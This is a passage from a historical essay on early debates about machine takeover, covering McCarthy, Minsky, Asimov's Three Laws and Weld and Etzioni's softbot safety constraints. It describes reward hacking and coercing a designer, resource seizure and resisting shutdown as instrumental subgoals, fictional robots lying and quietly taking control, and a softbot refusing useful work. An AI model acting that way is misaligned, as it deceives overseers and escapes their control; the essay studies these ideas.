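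McCarthy later wrote in a book review that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. He wrote this decades afterwards, but the account is unusually frank and shows that he broke with cybernetics deliberately. Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, drew on unpublished archives and found that relations between the two fields in the 1950s were complex. AI did not simply succeed cybernetics, and Oliver Selfridge, who helped McCarthy and Marvin Minsky establish AI, had gone to MIT to study with Wiener.

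McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM wrote the proposal for the 1956 workshop in August 1955. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it, and one of their aims was to find out how to make machines "improve themselves". The Rockefeller Foundation gave them half of what they asked for. Judith Hertog, writing in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, quotes McCarthy's hope that by the summer he would have a model of a thinking machine "fairly close to the stage of programming in a computer", but he did not have one by then. The workshop consisted largely of brainstorming, and few people stayed throughout. Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, concludes that it did not produce the advances its organisers had promised but did set the new field apart from its rivals.

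Newell and Simon demonstrated a program there that solved problems in mathematics, and similar programs took over the field in the next few years. Husbands, Holland and Wheeler write in *The Mechanical Mind in History* (2008) that the new movement won substantial financial and industrial support in the 1960s as cybernetics lost influence. Newell justified the General Problem Solver (GPS) partly as groundwork for better military command and control systems.

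Wiener refused military work after the war and turned down government and corporate money that might compromise his independence. In his introduction to the 1989 edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Steve Heims says that most of Wiener's scientific colleagues came to see him as "an eccentric at best" outside mathematics. All this made it hard for him to build a rival field, however good his arguments were. By 1960, when *Science* published his warning about machines' purposes, the people he most needed to persuade worked in artificial intelligence, a field whose founder had chosen its name partly to distance it from him.

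### Neural networks and *Perceptrons*

Some researchers still wanted to build machines that worked like brains. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a network of artificial nerve cells that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. In its simplest form, a perceptron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, as Samuel's checkers program did with its features, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Minsky had worked on learning networks before he turned to symbols.

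In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such devices cannot do. In the smallest example, a perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, should answer "yes" only when exactly one of them is 1. Its weights are a and b, and its threshold is t. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so t cannot be negative. When only one input is 1, the answer must be "yes", so a and b must each be greater than t. Their sum is then greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. But when both inputs are 1, the answer must be "no", so a + b cannot be greater than t. No choice of weights and threshold satisfies all these conditions.

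A network with an extra layer of cells between input and output can solve the problem. Minsky and Papert knew that more layers gave more power, but nobody then had a good general method for training such networks, and they doubted that adding layers would be fruitful. The common claim that their book ended research on neural networks exaggerates its effect, since progress had already slowed and symbolic AI was attracting the money and the students. Husbands and colleagues note that work on networks never quite disappeared, and from the late 1980s better training methods brought it back to the centre of the field.

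The episode also affected the argument about takeover, because trained networks were the one exception Samuel had allowed in his reply to Wiener, and only if they became practical. For most of the next two decades, very few researchers were trying to make them practical.

### Whether the split made the worry fade

Two kinds of evidence support the idea that symbolic AI made people stop worrying about machine purpose. First, researchers who build programs like GPS never have to discover their program's goal, so their work doesn't lead them to study Wiener's question. Second, the people who gave the warnings all had ties to cybernetics. Wiener founded the field, and Turing and Good both belonged to the Ratio Club, a group of British scientists interested in brains and machines that held most of its meetings between 1949 and 1953.

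However, the field a researcher belonged to explains less about their view of takeover than it seems to. Turing's forecast depended on machines that learn and Good's on machines that design better machines, and neither needed a theory of feedback. The Dartmouth organisers hoped for machines that improve themselves, so symbolic AI shared the most alarming part of Good's argument.

Cybernetics did not reliably make people afraid of machines either. In a passage of *Cybernetics* written in 1947, Wiener said he feared that the new science would concentrate power in the hands of the people who controlled it. Later British cyberneticians had other interests. Stafford Beer advised companies and designed a communications network for Salvador Allende's government in Chile, and Gordon Pask built an electrochemical device that he hoped would grow an artificial ear. Husbands and colleagues welcome the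 return of biologically inspired methods but dismiss talk of superintelligent robots enslaving humanity as "wild ravings".

The split from cybernetics probably made Wiener's question easier to neglect, because it removed both the vocabulary he had used to pose it and the machines that made it concrete. Symbolic researchers could still raise the question, which remained open. McCarthy later wrote about which motives designers should give a machine, and he treated this as a choice they would be free to make.

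## The argument that machines would lack human motives

Samuel denied that a machine could have a will at all. McCarthy accepted that a machine could have goals, and expected machines to become more intelligent than people, but he thought they would lack the particular wants that make people dangerous to one another. Someone who agrees with him can accept Turing's forecast that machines will outstrip human powers and still reject his conclusion that they will take control. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

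1. People want power, freedom and status because evolution and upbringing gave them those wants. Ancestors who competed successfully for food, mates and rank left more descendants, and parents and societies then shape each child's ambitions.
2. A program has no such ancestry and no childhood.
3. Human motives are complicated, so they will not appear as a by-product of skill at solving problems. Somebody would have to program them in deliberately.
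4. Nobody has a good reason to do so, because a machine that resists control is useless to its owner.
5. People can therefore build machines far more intelligent than themselves that have no wish to rule them.

The programs of the period fitted this argument well. The General Problem Solver found proofs but had no motive to avoid being switched off, and Samuel's checkers program learned to beat him with no goal beyond reaching better positions. Animals also show that ambition does not depend on intelligence, since cockerels have very little intelligence and still fight for rank. People may associate the two only because every intelligent creature they have met also evolved.

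Journalists tended to make a simpler claim. Time's *The Mind in the Machine* said that desire is something "a computer cannot simulate or experience". Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, came closer to the point about evolution when he observed that even the lowest species can live and reproduce without human instruction, and no computer can. But a machine does not have to experience desire to work towards a goal or to be dangerous, as target-seeking torpedoes show.

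### McCarthy's letter to Michie

In a draft article of 1974, McCarthy listed the public's fears about artificial intelligence, including the fear that machines "might develop a desire to conquer the world". He had already answered this fear in a letter of 21 April 1972 to Donald Michie, a leading British researcher in machine intelligence. The letter contained a numbered list of the positions McCarthy would take at a meeting Michie was organising on the social implications of such research, at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* (2023) dates the meeting to 11–15 June 1972.

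McCarthy thought robots and people were unlikely ever to be equal partners, as they are in science fiction, because a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent as soon as somebody ran it on the next generation of computers. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that can design a better machine, but McCarthy's forecast requires only ordinary progress in the computer industry. He did not reassure people by claiming machines would stay weak.

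He also thought robots were unlikely to develop human-like goals of freedom or power, because programmers would have to make a deliberate effort to simulate "the human complexity of motivation". He thought it would be easier and better to program machines to "tell us how to achieve goals subject to constraints". For example, a government might ask a machine how to halve road deaths without banning cars or spending more than a certain sum, and officials would decide whether to follow its advice.

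McCarthy expected engineers to devise safeguards that would let people understand the consequences of following a computer's advice before they did so. He also thought AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies much better than they already did. He found the effect on human motives hardest to predict, and wondered what people would still want to do if they had full knowledge of the universe and power limited only by physical law.

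An adviser is safer than a machine that acts on its own conclusions. But the officials depend on it for the list of consequences as well as for the advice. Any large policy has countless consequences, and the machine can choose which to mention only if it knows what the officials care about, and the list is useful only if the machine reports truthfully. Good's hope that an ultraintelligent machine would explain how to control it raises the same difficulty. The constraints have a similar weakness, because people can state only those they think of, and a plan that satisfies all of them may still do something they would have forbidden.

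McCarthy knew that people might follow a machine too trustingly. In 1976 he commented on a draft by Minsky that discussed HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He distinguished programs that give advice from programs with "operational powers", and wrote that nobody should give such powers to a program they do not understand well where its actions could cause disaster. If people have to follow this advice to be safe, the machine's lack of ambition is not enough to protect them.

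McCarthy expected people's own interests to make them careful. In his memorandum *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), he wrote that people could prevent AI from getting out of hand if they wanted to, and that nobody would gain from an uncontrollable one, "even under conditions of human conflict". He thought the main danger was that "the bad guys" would use AI successfully. But people can build a machine they cannot control by mistake, or accept some risk of doing so to get ahead of a rival. The operators at Chernobyl did not want the reactor to explode in 1986, but they still ran a test on it without fully knowing its faults.

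### The machine with a reward button

McCarthy described a machine that might turn on its designer even if it had no human motives. He told Michie that a lot depended on how people achieved AI. He recommended that they first understand the nature of intelligence and then write programs based on that understanding, which he thought was most likely to succeed. The alternative was to build a system that improves itself in ways nobody understands, which he said might be dangerous without precautions. A machine programmed to make its designer press a reward button might find it easier to do this "by controlling him than by catering to his whims".

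Suppose a designer presses a reward button whenever a machine's work pleases him, and the machine does more of whatever led to a press. At first it can earn rewards only by working well. As it becomes more capable, it may discover that falsely reporting success earns the same reward with less effort, or that it can frighten the designer into pressing the button. Controlling him becomes an instrumental subgoal because he controls the button, not because the machine loves power or resents serving him.

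This does not strictly contradict what McCarthy wrote about freedom and power, since he ruled out only human-like goals. But it shows that a machine can seek control over people without having human-like goals and without its designer deliberately programming that aim. The designer only has to reward the machine for something it could also achieve by controlling him.

McCarthy's reassurance therefore depended on his forecast that people would build AI by understanding it. He dismissed existing work on self-improving systems as "too primitive to be dangerous", which was correct in 1972, and he thought policy on human-level AI could wait. But AI now relies on trained networks that their developers only partly understand, which is much closer to the approach he considered dangerous than to the one he recommended.

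### Robots without human emotions

In his 1976 comments, McCarthy argued that human motivation was a poor model for machines. People do not usually have one overall goal that all their other goals serve. A goal often begins by resembling something that once satisfied hunger or won approval, then becomes independent of that origin, and people may pursue it even when it works against what first led them to it. When people are tired, they change their minds about what they want to do over the next five years. Human motives also evolved under conditions unlike those of civilisation, or even of tribal society. McCarthy concluded that giving programs such motives would be both difficult and inappropriate. He preferred obedient programs that were required to give the user a full picture of the consequences of every course of action under consideration.

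McCarthy (1995) returned to the subject in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, arguing that robots will need considerable knowledge of their own mental processes to do the jobs people give them, but that designers will want only some features of human consciousness. One section is headed "Robots Should Not be Equipped with Human-like Emotions". He thought emotions such as anger and fear work partly by bringing whole classes of ideas to mind. An angry person thinks of ways to attack, and a panicking person stops weighing the alternatives. An engineer could imitate this by giving a robot a numerical fear level that affects which facts it reasons about, but McCarthy denied that such a mechanism would arise automatically from human-level intelligence. He thought a robot should treat danger as one consideration among its other goals. He also wanted designers to avoid robots that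 look sad or bored, because people would begin to treat them as persons.

McCarthy was probably right that anger and panic do not follow from intelligence alone. But his main worry about goals was that subgoals would stop serving their original purpose, as when someone who began saving money for his family neglects them in order to save more. He wanted robots to keep every subgoal subordinate. That would prevent the miser's mistake, but the machine with the reward button is dangerous because it keeps its aim of controlling the designer strictly subordinate to its aim of getting rewards.

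### Simon's replies and Neisser's objection

Simon was at least as confident as McCarthy about what machines would be able to do. In *Computer Intelligence*, Staples (1983) quotes him as seeing "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do. Simon responded to public fears mainly by explaining their causes. In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), he compared thinking machines with earlier blows to human pride. Copernicus had moved humanity from the centre of the universe, Darwin had denied it a separate creation, and Freud had cast doubt on its rationality. Simon was confident that people would again find a view of their place in the universe that gave them dignity and purpose. In a 1977 *Science* article, "What Computers Mean for Man and Society", he suggested that the most heated attacks on computers came less from worry about jobs or privacy than from people's objection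 to being seen as machines. He thought the new knowledge would do good or harm depending on the purposes people used it for.

Turing had made a similar diagnosis of people who did not want to believe that machines could think. Neither his diagnosis nor Simon's shows that the people it described were wrong. Simon's replies also did not address how a machine might choose harmful means to a purpose that somebody gave it. He was well placed to discuss this, because he had helped design the General Problem Solver, which set most of its own goals.

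Neisser, a psychologist who had worked on pattern recognition with Selfridge, agreed that programs lacked human motives but drew the opposite conclusion. In "The Imitation of Man by Machine", published in *Science* in January 1963, he listed three features of human thinking that computer programs lacked: it develops over a lifetime, it is bound up with emotions, and it almost always serves several motives at once. Neisser argued that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear other people. He thought programs' narrow motivation mattered little in technical work, where success is fairly easy to define, but a great deal if people used computers to make social decisions.

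An official choosing a route for a motorway might want to keep the cost down, but she also wants to keep her job, feels sorry for people who would lose their homes, and would be embarrassed to destroy a famous church. These other motives restrain her even if nobody mentions them in her instructions. A program that only minimises cost has none of them. McCarthy was thinking of the human motives that lead people to dominate others, while Neisser was thinking of the ones that hold them back. If a machine lacks ambition because it has no human history, it will also lack pity and shame.

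Neisser's objection does not prove that single-minded machines would be more dangerous than people. People with a full range of emotions have started wars, and many of the worst tyrants were fond of their friends. Neisser was also writing about computers that people trust with decisions, not machines that take control for themselves.

Simon's 1967 paper "Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition" answered the claim that programs must be single-minded. He argued that a program that does one thing at a time can still serve many needs. It can work on one goal until the result is good enough or its time runs out, then turn to another, and an urgent signal can interrupt the work. This was a good answer, but somebody still has to decide which needs to include and what counts as good enough. The easiest satisfactory plan may also be a harmful one, such as taking the neighbour's car.

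### Minsky's chess machine

The best-known example of a harmless goal that leads to a harmful subgoal is usually attributed to Minsky. The best account of its origin is in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), by the engineer Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired. Drexler recalls Minsky remarking, in a conversation of about 1990, that an infant learns language as a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that turning the resources of the universe into computers is a potential subgoal of a machine trying to play perfect chess.

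Chess has more than 10⁴⁴ possible positions. A computer that examined 10¹⁸ of them every second would need more than two hundred million times the age of the universe to examine them all. Clever methods can skip most positions, but perfect play would still take so much computing that a machine pursuing it would almost always do better with more computers. People own the materials for building those computers, and they might switch the machine off before it finished. A sufficiently capable machine could therefore have reasons to take the materials and keep people away from the switch, even if its only goal were chess.

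This applies only to a machine that can make plans about the world outside the game and carry them out. The chess programs of the period considered only legal moves, so they could not have formed a plan to acquire a computer. An instruction to use only the hardware provided would also rule out this plan. The designer would still have to anticipate other plans, such as persuading someone to install better hardware, and this becomes harder as the machine gets better at finding plans he has not considered.

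In the more familiar version, the machine is trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers. The Wikipedia article *Instrumental convergence* credits Minsky with suggesting that such a machine might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, has the machine convert all the matter in the solar system and describes the attribution to Minsky only as possible. The task and the amount of matter change from one telling to the next. Drexler took part in the conversation he describes, but he wrote his account some twenty-five years later. Minsky probably said something of this kind around 1990, but it is much less certain that he used the Riemann hypothesis.

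There is better evidence that Minsky worried about the general problem. Darrach (1970) quotes him as saying that "man's limited mind" might be unable to control such immense mentalities, though this is only a magazine reporter's version. In an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) warned that the more freedom people give a servant to choose its methods, the more they risk finding out too late that it has misinterpreted their goals. He thought the greatest risk would come from programs that pursue goals and also increase their own powers. People would be tempted to build these partly to avoid working out what they wanted. With machines that powerful, he wrote, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them to put their goals ahead of ours.

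The epilogue mentions neither chess nor the Riemann hypothesis, but the objection does not depend on them, since Wiener's bottle factory and McCarthy's reward button illustrate the same point. Minsky may not have found his own example very alarming. According to a biographical page, *Marvin Lee Minsky b1927*, he found such scenarios "hard to take seriously" because he was confident that people would test AI thoroughly before using it.

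## Asimov's Three Laws and the idea of built-in safety

McCarthy expected machines to be safe because nobody would give them dangerous motives. The American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had already proposed that engineers build protective motives into them. The robots in his stories obey three rules that their manufacturer fixes in their brains. He published the rules in 1942, nine years before Turing's broadcasts, and many readers came to regard them as the way to stop machines from turning on people.

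### The plot that Asimov rejected

In the magazine stories Asimov read when he was young, somebody invents a robot and the robot destroys him. He traced the plot to Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818) and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which took the word "robot" from the Czech for forced labour. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), by the Australian computing consultant Roger Clarke, describes how an inventor in the play named Rossum uses biological methods to mass-produce "men" as servants, who eventually rebel and wipe out humanity. Asimov complained, in a passage reproduced on a University of Michigan page, that he had tired of "this dull hundred-times-told tale" and resented the "faustian" view of science, in which people who seek knowledge bring ruin on themselves.

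Asimov called the fear that created beings will turn on their makers the Frankenstein complex. Aberystwyth University quotes his definition, "the unreasoning human fear of robots", which assumes the fear is unjustified. The two works he blamed are more complicated than the magazine stories. Shelley's creature becomes violent only after his maker abandons him and people reject him, and Čapek's robots are servants made by biological methods. Both are living beings with something to resent, so Asimov's reply fits the metal robots of the magazines better than Shelley's creature or Čapek's robots.

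In his introduction to *The Complete Robot*, Asimov recalled sitting down on 10 June 1939 to write a sentimental story about a robot nursemaid. As he wrote, he began to think of robots as "industrial products built by matter-of-fact engineers". Elsewhere he argued that knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, and that a robot is "simply another artifact". On this view, a robot that kills its maker is a badly designed product, like a pressure cooker that explodes.

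This is a better argument than it may look. It starts from the premise that machines can be dangerous, and it does not depend on their being stupid or lacking a will. Past experience also supports it, since engineers have made boilers, railways and aeroplanes much safer by studying accidents. But a hilt works because a knife does nothing by itself. A robot chooses among actions, so its safeguard has to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones in situations the designer never saw.

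### How the laws balance in "Runaround"

Asimov worked out the laws in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell, and first stated them in the story "Runaround", which Asimov (1950), in *I, Robot*, reprinted:

1. A robot must not injure people, or let them come to harm "through inaction".
2. It must do what people tell it to do, unless that would break the First Law.
3. It must keep itself from being destroyed, unless that would break either of the other two.

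In the "positronic" brains of Asimov's fictional robots, each law sets up a "potential", a push of a certain strength, and the robot follows the stronger push. The wording of the laws suggests a strict ranking, in which a robot ordered to walk into danger always goes, but the ranking holds only as long as the engineers and the people giving orders keep the strengths in the right proportion.

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun. Donovan sends their robot, Speedy, to a pool of it seventeen miles away. Because Donovan gives the order casually, the Second Law has only a weak effect. Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so his manufacturer has strengthened his Third Law. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which attacks iron, so the danger to Speedy grows as he approaches.

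Suppose that a casual order pushes Speedy forward with a strength of 3. For an ordinary robot, the danger pushes back with a strength that rises steadily from 0 at the edge of the gas to 2 at the pool. The order is always stronger, so the robot fetches the selenium. If the manufacturer triples the robot's self-protection, the opposing push rises from 0 to 6 and equals 3 halfway to the pool. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is Asimov's. Speedy can't go forward or leave, so he circles the pool and recites Gilbert and Sullivan as if he were drunk.

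The engineers first try to drive Speedy out by throwing jars of oxalic acid, which gives off more carbon monoxide in the heat. He backs away, then drifts in again as the gas clears, because they have only moved the point where the Second and Third Laws balance. Powell finally walks out into sunlight that will soon kill him, and Speedy carries him to the shade because the First Law outweighs the other two. When Donovan later orders Speedy to get selenium from another pool at all costs, he returns in forty-two minutes.

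Nothing in the robot has broken. Donovan gave a reasonable order, and the firm had a sensible commercial reason to protect an expensive product. The two decisions are dangerous only in combination, and nobody had considered them together. The engineers also have six older robots, but these cannot fetch the selenium because they will not move without a human rider. Their makers added this restriction to make robots look safe and head off a ban, and it now helps to trap the two men.

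### A weakened First Law in "Little Lost Robot"

"Little Lost Robot" (1947) takes place at a base where physicists sometimes expose themselves briefly to gamma rays. The doses do not hurt the men, but they can destroy a robot's brain. The robots keep rushing in to save the men, and no order can stop them, because the First Law outranks the Second. So the government has the manufacturer secretly build a few robots without the First Law's clause about inaction.

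McCarthy later argued that nobody would gain from a machine that people could not control. Asimov's story shows how people might weaken their control anyway, a little at a time and for practical reasons. Under the full First Law, the base loses time and expensive robots. The firm agrees to weaken the law because the government offers it a fortune and threatens it with laws against robots.

Susan Calvin, the firm's robot psychologist, finds the flaw in the shorter law. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it is quick enough to catch the weight. Letting go does not break the law, because the robot can still prevent the injury. Once the weight is falling, the robot can decide not to catch it and let the man die, because the shorter law does not require it to act.

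An irritated physicist insults one of the modified robots and tells it to "go lose yourself". It hides among sixty-two identical robots and lies when Calvin questions it. She argues that it resents being ruled by an inferior, as any creature would, and that only the First Law keeps robots obedient. Her colleague Bogert teases her about her "Frankenstein Complex" and gives a simpler explanation, that the robot is doing its best to carry out an urgent order.

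McCarthy would have rejected Calvin's theory because it gives the robot a human motive that nobody programmed. Bogert's explanation needs no such motive, since the robot lies as a means of staying lost. Calvin sets up a test in which a robot must apparently cross deadly electric cables to save a man, and she expects only the modified robot to stay in its seat. All sixty-three stay because the modified robot, still trying to stay lost, has persuaded the others overnight that a destroyed robot saves nobody. When Calvin finally identifies it, it attacks her so that no one will find it. It also boasts of its intelligence during the attack, which suggests that Asimov sided with Calvin. Bogert meant his explanation to be reassuring, but it is the more worrying of the two because it implies that a careless remark could lead an obedient machine to deceive people.

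### Rule by kindness

Robots can also take charge while obeying all three laws. In "Reason" (1941), a robot on a space station that beams solar power to Earth refuses to believe that people built him. He bars Powell and Donovan from the control room and promises them food, clothing and shelter for the rest of their lives. Clarke explains this by the First Law. The robot knows he can hold the beam steadier than the men can, and an unsteady beam would kill people, so he must keep the men away from the controls. He disregards orders to hand them back because the First Law overrides the Second. The same reasoning applies to any machine that is better than people at preventing harm and ranks preventing harm above obedience.

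"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) extends this to the whole planet. Great calculating machines run the economy, and according to EBSCO they make human conflicts avoidable "while making themselves indispensable". Clarke describes the machines making deliberate errors so that people will think the machines are fallible and that humans still have a role. Calvin accepts that the machines are now beyond detailed human control, but trusts them because the First Law gives them "the good of humanity at heart". Clarke observes that Asimov's robot takeover differs from earlier ones only in that the robots do not need force.

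In the last story in *I, Robot*, machines control human affairs and nobody has agreed to it, which is machine takeover by any ordinary definition. The situation resembles Butler's picture of people whom the machines keep well fed and perhaps happy. The machines break none of the three laws, because none requires a robot to let people govern themselves. A reader may think this a good arrangement, but the story is a counterexample to the claim that the laws would keep robots as servants.

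Asimov made the point more openly in *Robots and Empire* (1985). One of his robots works out a "Zeroth Law", which forbids harm to humanity and overrides the law against harming individuals. A human character objects that humanity is an abstraction nobody can point to, so a robot cannot see whether it has injured humanity. The robots adopt the law anyway because they think they can apply it better than anyone else. They eventually decide that choosing between groups of people is not enough and that they "must be able to shape" them.

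### Engineers and researchers who read Asimov

Joseph Engelberger built the first industrial robot, the Unimate, in 1958. Clarke quotes an account that Engelberger owed his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager, and reports that he later invited Asimov to write the foreword to his robotics manual. Engelberger was actually twenty-five when the book came out, though he could have read the stories in magazines as a teenager. Minsky, who was fourteen when "Runaround" appeared in March 1942, later said that the story had started him thinking about how minds might work. Both men drew on Asimov's idea of robots, not on his laws. A Unimate followed a fixed sequence of movements and could not detect whether a person was in its path, so it could not have obeyed the First Law.

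Clarke examined the laws as a possible design in two articles of 1993 and 1994 for *Computer*, a magazine for computing professionals. He used Asimov's plots as thought experiments and collected their difficulties:

- A robot has to decide what counts as harm. One that can read minds lies to people because the truth would hurt their feelings.
- It also has to decide who counts as human, so whoever writes the definition can leave some people out.
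- A robot can break the First Law without knowing it. One robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk, another serves the milk, and together they poison somebody.
- Engineers spread a complex machine's values through the whole system, so later generations may find them hard to change.

Clarke tried to repair the laws by adding the rules that the stories seem to assume. One forbids a robot to act unless the laws govern its actions, and another forbids it to help build a robot that is exempt. The longer list was harder to interpret than the original three, and he concluded that no set of rules could reliably constrain robots, which is more than his evidence supports. Asimov wanted plots and was relieved that the laws were ambiguous enough to keep supplying them, so the stories are not evidence of how often such failures would happen. They also concern only one family of rules. But the problems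 of defining harm and acting on incomplete knowledge do not depend on any plot, and a designer would face them from the start.

### Trying to define harm for a program

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, worked on "softbots", programs that carry out tasks on a computer for a user. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), they imagined a softbot that is ordered to free some disk space and deletes irreplaceable documents to do it. Wiener had warned about incomplete orders of this kind in 1960. Weld and Etzioni proposed giving the program a short list of things it must not do, whatever its orders.

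Their programs were planners, which search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal, much as the General Problem Solver did. A user gives the planner a "dont-disturb" constraint, which is a statement C about the world. Call the starting state W₀ and the state after the j-th action Wⱼ. A plan is safe if, at every step j and for every object to which C could apply:

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ.

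For the documents, C is the condition that each file either still exists or has a copy on tape. The planner must preserve C wherever it already holds, but need not repair cases where it was false from the start. Two such constraints cannot contradict each other, because a program that does nothing satisfies them all.

Whenever the planner considers a new action, it compares the action's effects with every constraint. If it finds a conflict, it has four options:

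1. It can ignore the conflict if the action changes nothing that was not already so at the start.
2. If the harmful effect occurs only under some condition, it can make sure that the condition does not hold.
3. It can add a step that makes the effect harmless.
4. It can refuse the action and look for another plan.

Deleting a document that has no copy conflicts with C. The first two options fail because the document exists and deletion always removes it. The planner can use the third option, copying the document to tape before deleting it. If it cannot do this and finds no other way to free the space, it disobeys the order, as Asimov's First Law requires.

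Weld and Etzioni added a weaker "restore" constraint that has the program clean up after itself, for example by repacking files it has unpacked. The constraint applies only at the end of the plan, and the user's orders override it. They acknowledged that their method might choose a plan that made a mess it could not clean up, even if another plan would have made none.

They had considered more ambitious methods. One was to score every possible state of the world by how good or bad it is, but a planner might then have to examine every plan to find the best. Another was to make the program prove each action harmless before taking it, which would require far too much computing. Their own method was quick because the program had much less to do. It also assumed that the program knew everything relevant about its surroundings, that nothing else changed them, and that every action had exactly the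 predicted result. These assumptions are almost reasonable for a program managing one user's files, but unrealistic for a robot on a street.

The clause about inaction gave Weld and Etzioni the most trouble. A program that tries to stop people from harming themselves has to guess what they are doing, and may undo their unfinished work. It might also refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. They expected users to find this extremely annoying. The physicists in "Little Lost Robot" had the same complaint, so their government deleted the clause.

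The larger gap, which McCarthy's constraints share, is that the program protects only what the user remembers to list. Weld and Etzioni made "harm" something a program could check by replacing it with such a list, and they asked at the end whether this was the right way to represent harm.

### What the laws did to fears of takeover

The laws influenced science fiction more than research. Stoddard (2006), in *Perfect Servants*, judges that Asimov's ideal servant almost entirely replaced the robot that destroys its creators, though this is truer of magazines than of films. Sawyer (1991), in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, reported that readers of his novel *Golden Fleece* kept asking about the laws because they thought AI researchers were following them, and he had to correct them. Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to* adds that the laws are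 now much better known than "Runaround". People who know the laws but not the stories can easily mistake the laws for a finished solution.

Little evidence suggests that the laws persuaded researchers to dismiss takeover. Samuel, McCarthy and Simon gave other reasons, and Sawyer's evidence comes from science-fiction readers who happened to question him. But McCarthy, like Asimov in his remark about hilts and banisters, was confident that engineers would devise safeguards. The laws gave that confidence a memorable example, and anyone who worried about robots could expect to hear that Asimov had dealt with the problem.

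Asimov gave his fictional robots brains that already understood "harm", "human" and "order". Programmers in symbolic AI could type the First Law into a computer as a sentence, but it would do nothing until somebody defined "harm" in terms of things the program could detect. Weld and Etzioni took Asimov's laws as a reason to start that work in a paper subtitled "a call to arms", published fifty-two years after "Runaround".

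## How newspapers, IBM and films shaped the reputation of the fear

Asimov's laws reached a public that already knew computers as "giant brains" from headlines. Journalists, salesmen and film-makers gave the fear of intelligent machines a reputation that had little to do with the arguments for or against it. That reputation matters because researchers may drop an idea that embarrasses them without refuting it.

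### Giant brains and fast adding machines

British newspapers took up the phrase "electronic brain" in the autumn of 1946, and Hartree wrote his letter to *The Times* that November to protest against it. In the United States, Edmund Berkeley, a consultant who had spent ten months in Harvard's computing laboratory, used a similar phrase in the title of his book *Giant brains; or, Machines that think* (Berkeley, 1949). He reasoned that since nobody knew how a human brain thinks, people should define thinking by behaviour. A person who adds 12 and 8 is thinking, and so is a traveller who reads a signpost and chooses a road. A computer can add, and it can check whether a number is bigger than 3 and choose its next procedure accordingly, so Berkeley concluded that it can think. By this standard even a desk adding machine thinks a little, so his argument supports a much weaker claim than his title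 suggests.

Berkeley discussed the danger in his last chapter, which treats *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* as warnings. He doubted that machines would threaten anyone of their own "free will", but he thought the danger would become great as soon as "antisocial human beings" got at the controls. The man who did most to popularise the alarming name "giant brain" thus saw the machines as tools. He also expected machines to put many people out of work. If people were reasonable, he wrote, an international agency would inspect the factories able to make guided missiles, and even the problems that scientists were solving on giant brains. He told any reader who found such a chapter out of place in a scientific book to skip it.

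Magazines were less careful. Ensmenger (2010) collects some of their headlines in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, a chapter of his history of programmers. *Time* asked "Can Man Build a Superman?" in a 1950 cover story on a Harvard computer, and *Collier's* later asked "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?" *Fortune* reported that "office robots" were about to remove people from clerical work.

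Many computer builders answered that their machines only did fast arithmetic and followed orders. Paul Armer, who ran the computing department at the RAND Corporation, admitted in "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines" (1960) that he had given this answer himself. By then he was trying to win a better hearing for research on machine intelligence, and the answer had become an obstacle. It fairly described what most computers did in 1950, but it left open what other programs might do, and the people who repeated it were often trying to calm an audience. Armer's admission is useful evidence because he had no reason to invent it, though it does not show how many of his colleagues believed what they were saying.

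The sober version of the warning fared worse in the press. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* explains why Wiener's 1949 essay for the *New York Times* never appeared. The editor rejected two drafts, then asked for a copy of the first so that he could combine them. Wiener declined because he thought this would take too much coordination. Readers missed his prediction that machines would do what we ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do". When he gave his lecture ten years later, newspapers presented him as a better-educated Samuel Butler, which gave him authority but also tied his argument to a satirist.

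### IBM's campaign

IBM dominated the computer market and had a lot to lose from nervous customers. American organisations had about 5,400 computers in 1960 and more than 74,000 by 1970. According to Ensmenger, IBM began trying in the early 1950s to reassure the public that computers were not about to "take over the world's affairs from the human inhabitants".

The romantic comedy *Desk Set* (1957) was part of this effort. Spencer Tracy plays an efficiency expert who brings a computer, EMERAC, into the reference library of a broadcasting company, where Katharine Hepburn and her staff suspect him of trying to replace them. IBM supplied equipment, operators and training. The film opens in an IBM showroom, and its closing credits thank the company and look as if an IBM machine had printed them. When a technician asks EMERAC about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, it malfunctions until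 someone repairs it with a hairpin. The payroll computer dismisses the whole research staff, the head of the network and Tracy's character, who is not on the payroll. These errors are funny because the characters can see that the machine is wrong and ignore it, whereas Wiener's operator does not know until too late that he should intervene.

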